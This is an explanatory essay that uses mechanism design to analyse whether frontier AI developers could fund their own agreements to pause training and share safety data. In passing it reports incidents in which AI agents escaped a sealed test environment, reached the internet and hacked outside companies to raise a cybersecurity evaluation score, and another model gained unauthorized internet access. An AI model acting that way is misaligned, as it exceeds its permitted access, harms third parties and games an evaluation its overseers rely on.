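# Self-financed agreements among AI developers to pause training and share safety data when each knows only its own progress

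## What would the developers agree on, and what does each know that the others do not?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable AI models. Several of their leaders have said that they would go slower if their rivals did the same. Whether the companies could make such a deal among themselves, without a government to enforce or fund it, is largely a question of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for parties who hold private information and will use it to their own advantage. Each developer knows its own progress and so has a fair idea of how much it would lose by pausing, while its rivals can only guess.

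The chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, both endorsed the idea of a joint slowdown at Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, and he answered, "I think so." New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West is no use unless the world agrees at least on minimum standards. The same week he shared a stage with Amodei and, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, wanted "a bit of a slightly slower pace". Amodei thought that AI might overtake humans at nearly everything within one or two years, but said he preferred Hassabis's forecast of five to ten. He said the obstacle to simply slowing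 down was that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides hold back.

Amodei was talking about China in that last remark, but Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* joined it to Hassabis's answer and described the executives as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by defecting whatever the other does. (Transformer also attributes "I would prefer that" to Amodei, but the transcripts from the Forum and in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) both attribute it to Hassabis.) Amodei said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the matter would come down to competition between himself and Hassabis, which he was "very confident" they could work out. So he thought the agreement between companies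 was the easy part. The theory of mechanism design gives reasons to doubt this, even for two companies that sincerely want a deal.

The prisoner's dilemma may also be the wrong model. Hassabis said his company would stop if the others did, and *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) derives the same behavior for firms facing high enough risk. If every developer would do the same, they share an interest in stopping and need a way to act on it. Wright doubted the sincerity of such statements, pointing out that it is easy to say yes to a pause when nobody expects the other developers to agree soon. A statement that is equally easy to make whether it is true or false gives rivals little information.

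In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the labs to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

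### A pause and a data exchange are different goods

A pause is an agreed stop or slowdown in training more capable models for a stated period. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that "pacing" does not mean stopping, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. He still expected it to be expensive because of the cost of monitoring and safety cases (written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use). In return, a developer gets a lower risk of disaster and more time for safety work, but it gets most of this benefit only if the others also slow down or stop.

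The term "safety data" covers the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, the results of alignment tests (which check whether a model does what its developer intends), reports of incidents, and methods for reducing risk. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes one incident, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026. Some of the company's agents had broken out of a sealed test environment, got onto the internet and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Any other developer running similar evaluations had reason to want the details quickly.

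Copying a test result costs almost nothing, and the company that ran the test keeps the result, but sharing it gives competitors useful information. A high score on a test of hacking ability indicates risk, but it also shows how capable the model is. A method that makes a model safer may let a competitor release sooner. Sharing also can't be undone, whereas a company that pauses training can resume when the pause ends.

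Private information also plays a different part in the two deals. Developers negotiating a pause need to know about each other's progress to decide whether stopping is worth it and who should compensate whom. In a data exchange, the private information is what they deliver, so reporting it dishonestly is the same as failing to deliver it. A developer that shares its test results also reveals information that the others can use when bargaining over a pause, so it has a reason to withhold them even where sharing would otherwise suit everyone.

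### What stays inside the company

The largest unknown for an outsider is the capability of models that a developer has trained but not released. Anthropic's Claude Mythos is the clearest case from 2026. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed on April 7 that the model had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. The news prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. Competitors who judged Anthropic's position by the products it had on sale would have misjudged it until Anthropic chose to disclose the model.

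The speed of internal research is harder still to observe. In June Anthropic said that Claude, its own model, was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. That figure bears directly on how fast the next model will arrive, and the public has it only because Anthropic volunteered it. (It is also just a share of code. How much faster the research goes as a result is a further question, and an outsider would have to take the company's word for the answer.)

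A developer's capability and speed determine how far a pause would set it back, which is what matters most in negotiating one. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing pre-training of its next flagship model, the first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) points out that he concedes in the notes to his essay that smaller-scale research will continue during the delay and recover some, but not all, of the lost time. Anthropic can make a decent estimate of how much, but a rival knows only that the setback is shorter than the delay, and has no good way of telling whether a six-week delay would set Anthropic back by five weeks or by one. If rivals are this uncertain about an announced delay with a public minimum length, they would be much less certain about a developer's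 claim of how far a future pause would set it back.

There is some evidence that secrets leak between developers. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reports that people at the top labs, when asked whether secrecy slows the field down, usually said no, because staff move between companies so quickly that the research might as well be published. Hassabis disagreed. Both can be partly right. People who change employers take ideas and techniques with them, but what they know about recent test scores and upcoming training schedules soon goes out of date, and a developer's losses from a pause depend on those facts. Rivals probably have a rough idea of each other's methods but know little about each other's current progress.

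Developers can prove some of what they know privately. Economists call information *hard evidence* when a party can withhold it but cannot fake it. An old flaw in widely used software is a fair example, because whoever finds one can keep quiet about it but cannot invent one, since other engineers can check. Letting an outside evaluator run an unreleased model on fresh problems would provide the same kind of evidence about capability in general. However, the flaw proves only that someone found it, and it takes more to prove that a model did so unaided. A developer can also prove that it has a strong model, but not that it has no stronger one on another cluster. Others would have to take anything else it says about itself on trust.

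### Two invented developers

The argument is easier to follow with numbers, and the ones here are fictitious. Suppose that two developers are considering a joint pause of fixed length, and that each would gain 6 billion dollars from it, counting everything that a safer and calmer period is worth to the company. Each also bears a cost from pausing, c₁ for the first developer and c₂ for the second, which it alone knows. All that the other side knows is that the cost lies somewhere between 0 and 12 billion, with every value equally likely, and that the two costs are independent of each other. The net value of the pause to the first developer is then

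v₁ = 6 − c₁

and likewise v₂ = 6 − c₂ for the second. Both values run from −6 to 6.

If there is no deal, the two developers keep racing. This is the *default*, and its value is set at 0 as a reference point. Any harm from racing is already counted in the 6 billion gained by stopping, so the zero does not mean that racing is harmless.

The pause is worth having for the two companies together when v₁ + v₂ is at least zero, that is, when their costs sum to at most 12. This happens half the time. A perfectly informed and benevolent referee who ordered a pause in exactly those cases would produce an average joint gain of 2 billion, counting cases with no pause as zero.

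Two of the example's simplifying assumptions are doubtful. The first is that the developers' progress is independent. The companies buy similar chips and hire from the same pool of people, so a breakthrough at one makes a breakthrough at another more likely. The second is that each developer's progress affects only its own cost. Learning that a rival is far ahead might change what the pause is worth to a developer. Economists call this harder case *interdependent values*.

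### What a good agreement has to do

Mechanism design calls the private fact a *type*. Here the type is the cost of pausing. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns the developers' reports into a decision and a set of payments. Write r₁ and r₂ for the costs that the two developers report, which may or may not be the true ones. The rule specifies x(r₁, r₂), equal to 1 if the pause goes ahead and 0 if not, and t₁(r₁, r₂) and t₂(r₁, r₂), the money that each developer receives, with a negative number for a payment out. The first developer ends up with

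U₁ = x · v₁ + t₁

which is the value of the pause if there is one, plus whatever money comes its way. The rule is assumed to bind once the reports are in. That is a large assumption for companies with no court standing behind their deal, and it separates two problems that Amodei's word "enforceable" runs together: getting the truth before the decision, and getting compliance after it. The definitions here concern the first.

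A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if no developer gains by misreporting its type. This comes in two strengths. Under the stronger, *dominant-strategy* version, honesty is best whatever the other side reports:

x(c₁, r₂) · v₁ + t₁(c₁, r₂) ≥ x(r₁, r₂) · v₁ + t₁(r₁, r₂), for every true cost c₁, every false report r₁ and every report r₂ by the rival.

The weaker, *Bayesian* version asks only that honesty be best on average, when the rival is honest and its cost follows the known distribution:

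E[x(c₁, c₂) · v₁ + t₁(c₁, c₂)] ≥ E[x(r₁, c₂) · v₁ + t₁(r₁, c₂)], where E is the average over the rival's possible costs c₂.

The same conditions apply to the second developer. A dominant-strategy rule works even if the two companies have very different beliefs about each other, whereas a Bayesian rule works only if both are roughly right about how the other's costs are distributed. That requirement is hard to meet in an industry where one disclosure can overturn everyone's estimates.

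Real negotiators haggle and bluff rather than enter a number into a formula. A result called the *revelation principle* lets us set those details aside. Suppose that, in some negotiating procedure, each developer acts in the way that serves it best given how the other acts. Now replace the procedure with a neutral agent who asks each developer for its true cost, negotiates on its behalf exactly as it would have with that cost, and puts the result into effect. A developer could gain by lying to the agent only if it could have gained in the original negotiation by acting as though its cost were different, and by assumption it could not. So every outcome that some negotiation can reach can also be reached by a rule under which both sides tell the truth. The principle is mostly useful for showing what is impossible, because if no truthful rule has the properties you want, no negotiating format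 has them either.

The principle guarantees only that honesty is one stable way to play under the new rule, and there may be others. Its simplest form also assumes that any developer can send any message, which is false when some can produce hard evidence and others cannot. The agent must then ask for the proof along with the number.

The deal has to be *voluntary*, meaning each developer must expect to do at least as well inside it as under the default. Economists call this condition individual rationality, and the point at which it has to hold makes a great difference.

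- Before a developer learns its type (*ex ante*), the requirement is that the average of U₁ over all possible costs of both developers be at least 0.
- After it has learned its own type but not the other's (*interim*), the average of U₁ over the rival's costs must be at least 0 for *every* value of c₁.
- After all types are known (*ex post*), U₁ must be at least 0 for every pair of costs.

Each condition is stricter than the one above it. Under the crude rule "always pause, no payments", the average cost and the gain are both 6 billion, so a developer that did not yet know its cost would have no objection. If it then learns that its cost is 9 billion, it refuses because it would lose 3 billion. A developer with a cost of 3 billion gains a net 3 billion from a pause, so an even chance of one is worth 1.5 billion to it, and it would pay 1 billion up front for that chance. But half the time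 it will have paid for nothing and will wish that it had stayed out. The interim condition suits companies in the middle of a development cycle, because they already know a lot about where they stand. A deal signed before anyone has planned the next generation of models is closer to the ex ante case. If a party can withdraw from the contract when it dislikes the result, only the ex post condition offers any protection.

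*Efficiency* means that x = 1 exactly when v₁ + v₂ ≥ 0. This definition includes only the developers' gains and losses, so if a pause also protects the public, the developers will pause less often under an efficient rule than the public would like.

*Budget balance* means that the payments cancel out for every pair of reports:

t₁ + t₂ = 0.

In some applications economists can relax the requirement that payments balance. A government can keep the money it raises by auctioning radio licences, or use taxes to cover a shortfall in funding a bridge. A voluntary deal among AI developers has no treasury behind it, so if the formula says that both companies are owed money, nobody is there to pay them. A surplus is also a problem. The companies could in principle promise to destroy it, and some well-known rules depend on such a promise. But once the reports are in and the decision is made, both companies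 would rather share the money, and nothing stops them from renegotiating. They know this when they make their reports, so the prospect of getting the money back distorts the incentives that destroying it was meant to correct. Handing the surplus to an outside body with a legal claim to it would be more credible, though the developers would still lose that money.

### Why asking is not enough

Suppose first that the two developers in the example use no money. Each says yes or no, and they pause if both say yes. Neither has a reason to lie, since a developer wants the pause if its cost is below 6 and doesn't if its cost is above 6. But both costs fall below 6 only a quarter of the time, whereas the pause is worth having half the time. The average joint gain is 1.5 billion out of a possible 2 billion.

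As long as there are no payments, letting developers report their costs instead of voting yes or no does not help. Under the rule "pause if the reported costs sum to at most 12", a developer that wants the pause would report a cost of zero and one that does not would report 12, so the reports would carry no more information than the votes.

What the vote misses are the lopsided cases. Say the first developer has a cost of 3 and the second a cost of 8. The first gains 3 from a pause, the second loses 2, and together they are 1 billion better off. Any payment from the first to the second of between 2 and 3 billion would leave both content. So let them report their costs, pause if the sum is at most 12, and split the joint gain equally. The formula that does this is

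t₁ = (r₁ − r₂) / 2, with t₂ = −t₁, whenever there is a pause.

If the developers honestly report 3 and 8, the first pays 2.5 billion and each ends up 0.5 billion ahead. If everyone told the truth, this rule would have every other property on the list: training would pause in exactly the right cases, the payments would sum to zero, and no developer would ever regret taking part.

Nobody would tell the truth, though. Look at the first developer's position, with its true cost of 3, and suppose that its rival is honest. For every extra billion that it claims, it receives half a billion more (or pays half a billion less) whenever the pause goes ahead. The price of exaggerating is that some pauses fall through. But the first ones to go are those in which the costs already summed to nearly 12, where there was almost no joint gain to lose. A little exaggeration is therefore always profitable for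 any developer whose cost is under 12. Setting the marginal gain against the marginal loss gives the best report against an honest rival:

r₁ = 4 + (2/3) · c₁.

A developer with a cost of 3 billion does best by claiming 6 billion. Its average profit rises from about 1.69 billion to 2.25 billion, but the chance of a pause falls from three quarters to one half. If the rival's cost is 4 billion, the developer that lies receives 1 billion instead of paying 0.5 billion. If the rival's cost is 8 billion, the reports sum to 14 billion and there is no pause, even though a pause would have made both companies richer.

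The second developer can make the same calculation. Both companies may want the pause, and may have said so publicly, but the formula pays a developer more for claiming a higher cost, and outsiders cannot check that claim without hard evidence. For honesty to be a dominant strategy, a developer's report may change the money it receives only by changing whether the pause goes ahead. An equal split breaks this condition because a developer's payment rises with the cost it claims.

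## Why can two developers not always pay each other into an efficient pause?

An equal split of the gain fails because it rewards developers for exaggerating. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that for two parties, usually no other payment formula works either. They consider a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to itself but can only guess its worth to the other. If the two ranges of possible values overlap, no way of negotiating will transfer the object in exactly the cases where the buyer values it more, unless an outsider puts in money or one of the two accepts a deal on which it expects to lose.

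The proof assumes that every value within a party's range is possible and that one party's value carries no information about the other's. It also assumes that both parties are risk neutral, so that a guaranteed billion is worth the same to them as an even chance of two billion, and that each party's payoff is its money plus the value of the object if it holds it. Each party decides whether to take part when it knows its own value but not the other's (the interim condition). If either refuses, the seller keeps the object and the buyer keeps its money.

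### The pause as a sale

Two developers agreeing to a pause do not look like a buyer and a seller, because both give something up and both benefit. The arithmetic is the same, though. Let the second developer be the seller. It gives up training time, at a cost of c₂, which lies between 0 and 12 billion dollars. The first developer is the buyer, and its value as a buyer is

b = 12 − c₁

which also lies between 0 and 12. The 12 is the 6 billion that each company gains from a pause, with both amounts credited to the buyer for bookkeeping purposes. The price then passes the seller's share back:

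p = 6 + (net payment from the first developer to the second).

A price of 6 billion therefore means that no money changes hands. With costs of 3 and 8 billion, the buyer's value is 9 and the seller's cost is 8, so a price of 8.5 leaves each company half a billion better off, just as the payment of 2.5 billion does under the equal split. A sale is worth making when b is at least c₂, or equivalently when c₁ + c₂ ≤ 12. Without a sale, both companies keep racing. It makes no difference which company is the seller. The example also meets the conditions of the theorem, because the two costs are independent, every cost between 0 and 12 billion is possible, and the buyer's and seller's ranges coincide.

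### Where the money runs out

Take any rule under which honest reporting is best on average and the pause happens exactly when it should. Write q(c) for the chance of a pause when a developer has cost c. The rival's cost then has to be at most 12 − c, so

q(c) = (12 − c) / 12.

A developer with a cost of 3 billion pauses three quarters of the time, and one with a cost of 4 billion pauses two thirds of the time.

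Let U(c) be the average profit, including payments, of an honest developer with cost c. A developer with a cost of 3 billion could claim a cost of 4 billion. It would then get U(4) plus two thirds of a billion on average, because it would pause two thirds of the time and each pause would cost it 1 billion less. Honesty is therefore its best choice only if U(3) exceeds U(4) by at least two thirds of a billion. A developer with a cost of 4 billion could likewise claim 3 billion, but it would then bear an extra billion three quarters of the time. For honesty to be its best choice, U(3) can exceed U(4) by at most 0.75 billion.

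Nothing in this reasoning depends on the payment formula. Smaller steps bring the two bounds together, and profit turns out to fall by exactly q(c) for each unit of cost. Adding up the differences from c to the top of the range gives

U(c) = U(12) + (12 − c)² / 24.

Economists call this the envelope argument. *Efficient Mechanism Design* (Krishna and Perry, 1998) proves its general form, which is that any two honest rules that lead to the same decisions give a participant the same expected payoff, apart from a constant. So whoever designs the payments for an efficient pause can choose only U(12) for each developer, the profit it would make if it had the highest possible cost.

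Under the efficient rule, a developer with a cost of 12 would pause only if its rival's cost were exactly zero, so its gain from signing, U(12), consists entirely of money. If U(12) is below zero, the developer will not sign because it does better by racing. Krishna and Perry call this developer the "most reluctant" type. If it is willing to take part, so is every developer with a lower cost.

If U(12) is zero, the least that keeps the deal voluntary, a developer with cost c must gain (12 − c)² / 24. This averages 2 billion over all costs between 0 and 12, so the pair must gain 4 billion on average. Efficient pausing produces an average gain of only 2 billion, so the other 2 billion has to come from outside. Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula for the smallest possible subsidy gives the same figure. The subsidy is 1/6 when values run evenly from 0 to 1, and a sixth of 12 billion is 2 billion.

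The subsidy is as large as the pause's total value to the two developers. A developer with low costs can claim to have high costs, so the deal has to pay it enough that it gains nothing by lying. At a cost of 3 billion, this means an average profit of 3.375 billion, exactly twice what the developer would get from an equal split if both sides were honest. Both developers need this much, so together they need twice what the pause is worth to them, and the subsidy has to cover the difference.

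A self-financed deal can still bring about some pauses, and Myerson and Satterthwaite use the same accounting to work out which ones. On the scale of the example, the pauses that go ahead must be worth at least 6 billion on average to the two companies together, whatever the rules of the negotiation. The average efficient pause is worth only 4 billion, because many efficient pauses are barely worth having. The yes-or-no vote meets the 6 billion minimum exactly, since each developer gains 3 billion on average when both say yes.

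### Payments that make honesty safe

Economists have long known how to make honesty a dominant strategy in decisions of this kind. Vickrey, Clarke and Groves worked out the payments between 1961 and 1973, and the general scheme bears their names. It makes each developer bear the effect of its own report on the other. In the generous version, each receives the other's reported net value whenever there is a pause:

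t₁ = 6 − r₂ and t₂ = 6 − r₁.

If there is no pause, nobody pays anything. If there is a pause, the first developer ends up with v₁ + (6 − r₂), which is the joint gain if the second developer's report is true. The first developer wants a pause exactly when this sum is positive, and an honest report produces a pause in exactly those cases, whatever the second developer reports. Neither developer can end up worse off than if it had raced.

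Each developer receives the entire joint gain, which creates the deficit. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2018), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, describe the same problem for an ordinary sale. If the seller receives the buyer's full value and the buyer pays only the seller's value, the organizer runs a deficit equal to the whole gain from trade. In the example, the average deficit is again 2 billion. Krishna and Perry use this to give a shorter proof of the theorem. The generous version gives the most reluctant type no net gain, so no other efficient, honest and voluntary rule can collect more money from the developers, and if this version runs a deficit, every such rule does.

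Clarke's *pivotal* version avoids the deficit. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) presents it for a joint project that some participants want and others oppose, much like a pause. A developer pays only if its report changes the decision, and it pays the amount the other developer loses as a result. Nobody receives a payment. The table compares the two versions for three pairs of costs, in billions of dollars.

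| Costs | Pause? | Generous version: profits | Generous version: outside money needed | Pivotal version: profits | Pivotal version: money collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | yes | 7 and 7 | 7 | 5 and 2 | 0 |
| 3 and 8 | yes | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 and −2 | 2 |
| 3 and 10 | no | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and −3 | 3 |

With costs of 3 and 8, the second developer has to sit through a pause that leaves it 2 billion worse off, and it gets no compensation. With costs of 3 and 10, it prevents a pause that the first developer wanted and pays 3 billion for doing so. Osborne and Rubinstein remark that people may find it unacceptable to pay for a project that never happens. The average profit of a developer under the pivotal version is

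U(c) = (12 − c)² / 24 − 1.5

which is below zero for every cost above 6 billion. Half of all possible developers would refuse to sign, and they are the same ones that would vote against an unpaid pause.

The pivotal version also collects 1 billion on average, and the developers must not get it back. Osborne and Rubinstein show that sharing the proceeds makes lying profitable again. Suppose the costs are 5 and 1, and the developers split all payments equally. If both are honest, the pause goes ahead without payments and the first developer makes 1 billion. If the first developer instead claims a cost of 10, the pause still goes ahead, but the second developer's report becomes decisive, so it pays 4 billion. Half of that goes to the first developer, which ends up with 3 billion.

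On average, the two versions differ only in the constant U(12), which is zero in the generous version and −1.5 billion in the pivotal one. For the payments to cancel out, the two developers' constants would have to add up to −2 billion, for example −1 billion each. Such designs exist, but a developer that already knows its costs are high would expect to lose by joining.

Requiring both developers to join would not solve the problem if honesty must be a dominant strategy. Green and Laffont proved in the 1970s that rules that make honesty a dominant strategy cannot in general be both efficient and budget-balanced. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (Nath and Sandholm, 2016) starts from this result.

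*Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (Nakamura, 2026) shows that when a deal is voluntary and honesty is a dominant strategy, two parties can do without a subsidy if they know the size of any joint gain to within a factor of two. Suppose both developers know that a pause, if it is worth having at all, is worth between 2 and 4 billion to them jointly. A rule can then give each of them the joint gain minus 2 billion. If their costs are 3 and 6 billion, the joint gain is 3 billion, so each developer keeps 1 billion and neither may have the remaining 1 billion. To avoid this waste as well, they would need to know the joint gain exactly. In the running example, the joint gain can be anything up to 12 billion, so the developers know far too little to do without a subsidy.

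### How much rests on the assumptions

Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that their result fails if the possible values have gaps between them. Suppose each developer's cost of pausing is either 2 billion or 11 billion. If both costs are low, a pause gains the companies 8 billion. If one is high, they lose 1 billion between them, and if both are high they lose more. A simple vote always gives the right answer in this case. Any small chance of costs in between brings the impossibility back, although a small chance does only a little harm. This case might fit developers if the cost of pausing depended almost entirely on whether a company had made one particular breakthrough, but progress in AI looks more like a matter of degree.

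Independence is a less plausible assumption, since the developers' progress is probably linked. McAfee and Reny showed in 1992 that when the two values are correlated, the parties can use side bets to get as close to efficiency as they like. Garratt and Pycia cite that result in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2015) but contrast their approach with it, since the bets can be large, whereas their lotteries never require the parties to stake more than they own.

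Garratt and Pycia drop a different assumption, that money simply adds to the value of the object. If a richer party would pay more for the object than a poorer one, lotteries can create extra gains, which may be enough to make efficient trade possible without a subsidy. In their simplest example, a draw gives one of the two parties both the object and all the money. Two AI companies would be very unlikely to agree to that. The general result doesn't require such an extreme lottery, but it does require that private information not affect the parties' preferences too strongly, and it applies less widely as preferences approach the standard case, where money simply adds to the object's value. Large developers with easy access to capital are probably close to that case, because a payment of 2 or 3 billion changes little about what the next billion is worth to them. Garratt and Pycia's solution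 may be more realistic for a smaller developer.

### When every developer would rather pause

The theorem also requires the buyer's and seller's ranges to overlap. In the example, whether they do depends on how much each company gains from a pause, which was 6 billion before and is now g. If g is 12 billion or more, no possible cost exceeds it, so every developer votes for the pause without being paid. In the sale, this means the buyer's lowest possible value is at least as high as the seller's highest possible cost, so any price between the two suits both sides and neither has to report anything.

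When g is between 6 and 12 billion, the theorem still holds but matters less as g grows. With g at 9 billion, efficient pausing is worth 6.25 billion on average and would require an outside subsidy of 3.25 billion, more than before. But a vote without any payments already achieves 81 percent of the possible gain, up from 75 percent in the original example. With g at 11 billion, the vote achieves 92 percent, so two developers with a large enough common interest would lose very little by not using payments.

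Several writers argue that the danger from advanced AI creates a common interest of this size. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes states racing to build superintelligence as facing a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that racing is against an actor's own interest once it counts the risks properly. If the same goes for companies, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the risk is high enough, then private information about progress hardly matters. The developers would have to convince each other that they will comply, but they would not have to compensate anyone. This conclusion depends heavily on the risk being high enough, however. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that a moratorium is in a country's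 own interest only when it rates the harm from a catastrophe above a certain threshold, and that below the threshold it races.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models developers who choose separately when to deploy. Its result seems to contradict the argument above: the size of a shared catastrophe does not deter racing, because the loss appears in every developer's payoff and cancels out when each decides when to deploy. But a binding joint pause changes the risk itself, so the loss does not cancel out when a developer compares pausing together with racing together. The result is a good reason to doubt that fear alone will slow anyone down, but it is little evidence about whether frightened developers would sign a pause that binds them all.

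A stronger reply is that developers may disagree about the size of the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses two forecasting groups' estimates of the risk of catastrophe at full speed. Its main estimate, 75 percent, comes from the AI Futures Project, and its cautious alternative, 25 percent, comes from Samotsvety. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the highest is conditional on AI development taking off at full speed and the others are not. Even so, the value of coordination depends heavily on which estimate is used. In the paper's model, a common rule for all developers lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points compared with racing if the full-speed risk is 75 percent, and by 21 points if it is 25 percent.

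Suppose each of the two invented developers gains from the pause in proportion to the reduction in risk it expects. If the higher estimate makes the pause worth 18 billion to a company, the lower one makes it worth about 5.5 billion. A company that believes the higher estimate would want the pause whatever its cost, while one that believes the lower estimate would want it slightly less than half the time. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside these companies, so a developer's own gain can be below 12 billion even if the world's gain is enormous.

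A few meetings are also unlikely to resolve this kind of disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 77 percent of the AI experts it surveyed thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 42 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about, and this belief correlated with their views on many other questions. AI safety researchers answered quite differently from academics and engineers. The survey was not designed to measure the opinions of the people who run the leading companies, but those companies employ and listen to experts from all these groups.

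Even developers that agree about the risk may weigh the future differently. A pause costs money now, but much of the benefit comes later. Suppose the benefit is worth 14 billion to each company and arrives in five years. At a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, the rate in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the benefit is worth just over 12 billion today, and every developer would agree to pause. A company that expects its investments to earn 20 percent a year would value the same benefit at 5.6 billion. Fear of the risk may also make people less patient. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), who found that a higher existential risk leads individuals to discount the future more heavily and invest less in reducing that risk.

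The theorem applies even when no developer is reluctant to pause, provided that rivals cannot rule out reluctance. Suppose that both companies privately value the pause at more than 12 billion, but each thinks the other might be sceptical of the risk or in a hurry. Either can then feign reluctance and ask for compensation, and the other cannot tell whether the demand is genuine. A developer's private type therefore includes its belief about risk as well as its progress. The belief is harder to check, because no test of a model can show what its developer's board believes.

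Public statements do narrow the range a little. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development in September 2026, even if it reduced their growth. A company that has said this in public will find it harder to claim later that a pause is worth little to it. Actions narrow the range further. Anthropic did not wait for its rivals to match its six-week delay, so it presumably thought the delay was worth its cost even if it acted alone. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them had gained unauthorized access to the internet, and said that this hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Some developers may therefore need no payment for pauses of a few weeks. But the cost of a pause rises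 with its length, and a developer that willingly stops for six weeks can still claim, truthfully or not, that six months would ruin it.

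## Which designs balance the budget, and what does each give up?

In the running example, no agreement can meet all five of these conditions without an outside subsidy: training pauses in exactly the right cases, developers report honestly, their payments cancel out, racing is the default, and developers consent when they already know their own costs. Two developers that give up any one condition except honesty can keep the rest. They can sign before they know their costs, accept fewer pauses, change what happens if they fail to agree, or find someone else to pay the subsidy, which is 2 billion dollars in the example.

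### Signing before anyone knows its cost

Under the pivotal rule, a developer pays for the harm its report actually does to the other developer. In 1979 Arrow, and separately d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, published a variant based on averages, which economists call the *expected-externality mechanism*. Each developer receives the benefit its report is expected to bring the other, averaged over every cost the other might have. This amount depends only on the developer's own report, so the other developer can pay it without being able to change it by reporting something different. Each developer receives its own amount and pays the other's, so the payments cancel.

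In the example, if the first developer reports a net value of v₁, the efficient rule leads to a pause whenever v₂ is at least −v₁. On average this is worth

(36 − v₁²) / 24

to the second developer. A developer that is indifferent to the pause (v₁ = 0) leaves the decision to its rival, which is worth 1.5 billion to the rival. A developer with the strongest possible view in either direction (v₁ = 6 or −6) takes the decision away from its rival, which then gets zero on average. Subtracting one developer's amount from the other's gives the payment that the first developer receives and the second one pays:

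t₁ = (v₂² − v₁²) / 24.

It never exceeds 1.5 billion in either direction.

To check that honesty is best, take a first developer with true value v₁ that reports w instead, while its rival is honest. The chance of a pause is (6 + w) / 12 and the average of v₂² is 12, so the developer expects

v₁ · (6 + w) / 12 + 0.5 − w² / 24.

Raising w slightly brings in v₁/12 per unit and costs w/12 per unit. The two are equal when w = v₁, so the truth is the best report. An honest developer with cost c then expects a profit of

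U(c) = (12 − c)² / 24 − 1.

Before it learns its cost, each developer expects to gain 1 billion, and together they get the full 2 billion that efficient pausing is worth. But once it knows its cost, a developer with the highest possible cost expects to lose 1 billion. Any developer whose cost is above about 7.1 billion expects a loss, so 41 percent of possible developers would refuse to sign.

More developers refuse to sign if they anticipate these refusals. A developer with a cost of 7.1 billion is indifferent about signing if its rival could have any cost. But if only developers with costs up to 7.1 billion sign, a rival that signs is more likely to favor a pause. With honest reports, the pair would then pause 69 percent of the time instead of 41 percent, and the borderline developer would expect to lose nearly 0.4 billion. So it refuses too, and the developer with the next-lower cost then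 has the same problem.

A developer that turns down a pause also suggests to its rival that it is close to something valuable, and the rival may respond by racing harder. Cramton and Palfrey (1990), in *Ratifiable Mechanisms*, study cases in which the value of the default depends on what the parties believe about each other, so what they infer from a disagreement matters. The prospect of a harder race makes refusing less attractive, but if someone refuses anyway, the race that follows could be worse than if nobody had proposed a deal.

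All this is a reason to sign early. One objection is that the leading developers already know roughly what their costs will be, and even rough knowledge can make joining a bad deal. A developer that knows only that its cost will fall in the upper half of the range expects to lose half a billion by joining. A company that leads today and has already ordered the chips for its next cluster probably knows at least that much.

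Developers can get around this by putting more than one pause into the same agreement. Suppose the deal covers a pause now and another in the next generation of models, and nobody yet knows anything about the costs of the second. The developer with the highest possible cost expects to lose 1 billion on the first pause and gain 1 billion on the second, so it is just willing to sign. Every other developer is strictly better off signing. Bargaining over several issues together is also more realistic. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa (2026) notes that single-issue negotiations are the exception in practice, and asks when efficient, voluntary deals over several assets need no outside money.

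An agreement covering two pauses has two weaknesses for AI developers. First, the developer that is ahead now will probably be ahead at the second pause too, so a high cost of pausing now suggests a high cost later. Adding a third or fourth pause helps with this, because leads are harder to predict further into the future. Second, a developer whose costs turn out to be high at the second pause will want to leave, so the agreement has to hold it to a promise made years earlier. Adding more pauses does not help with this.

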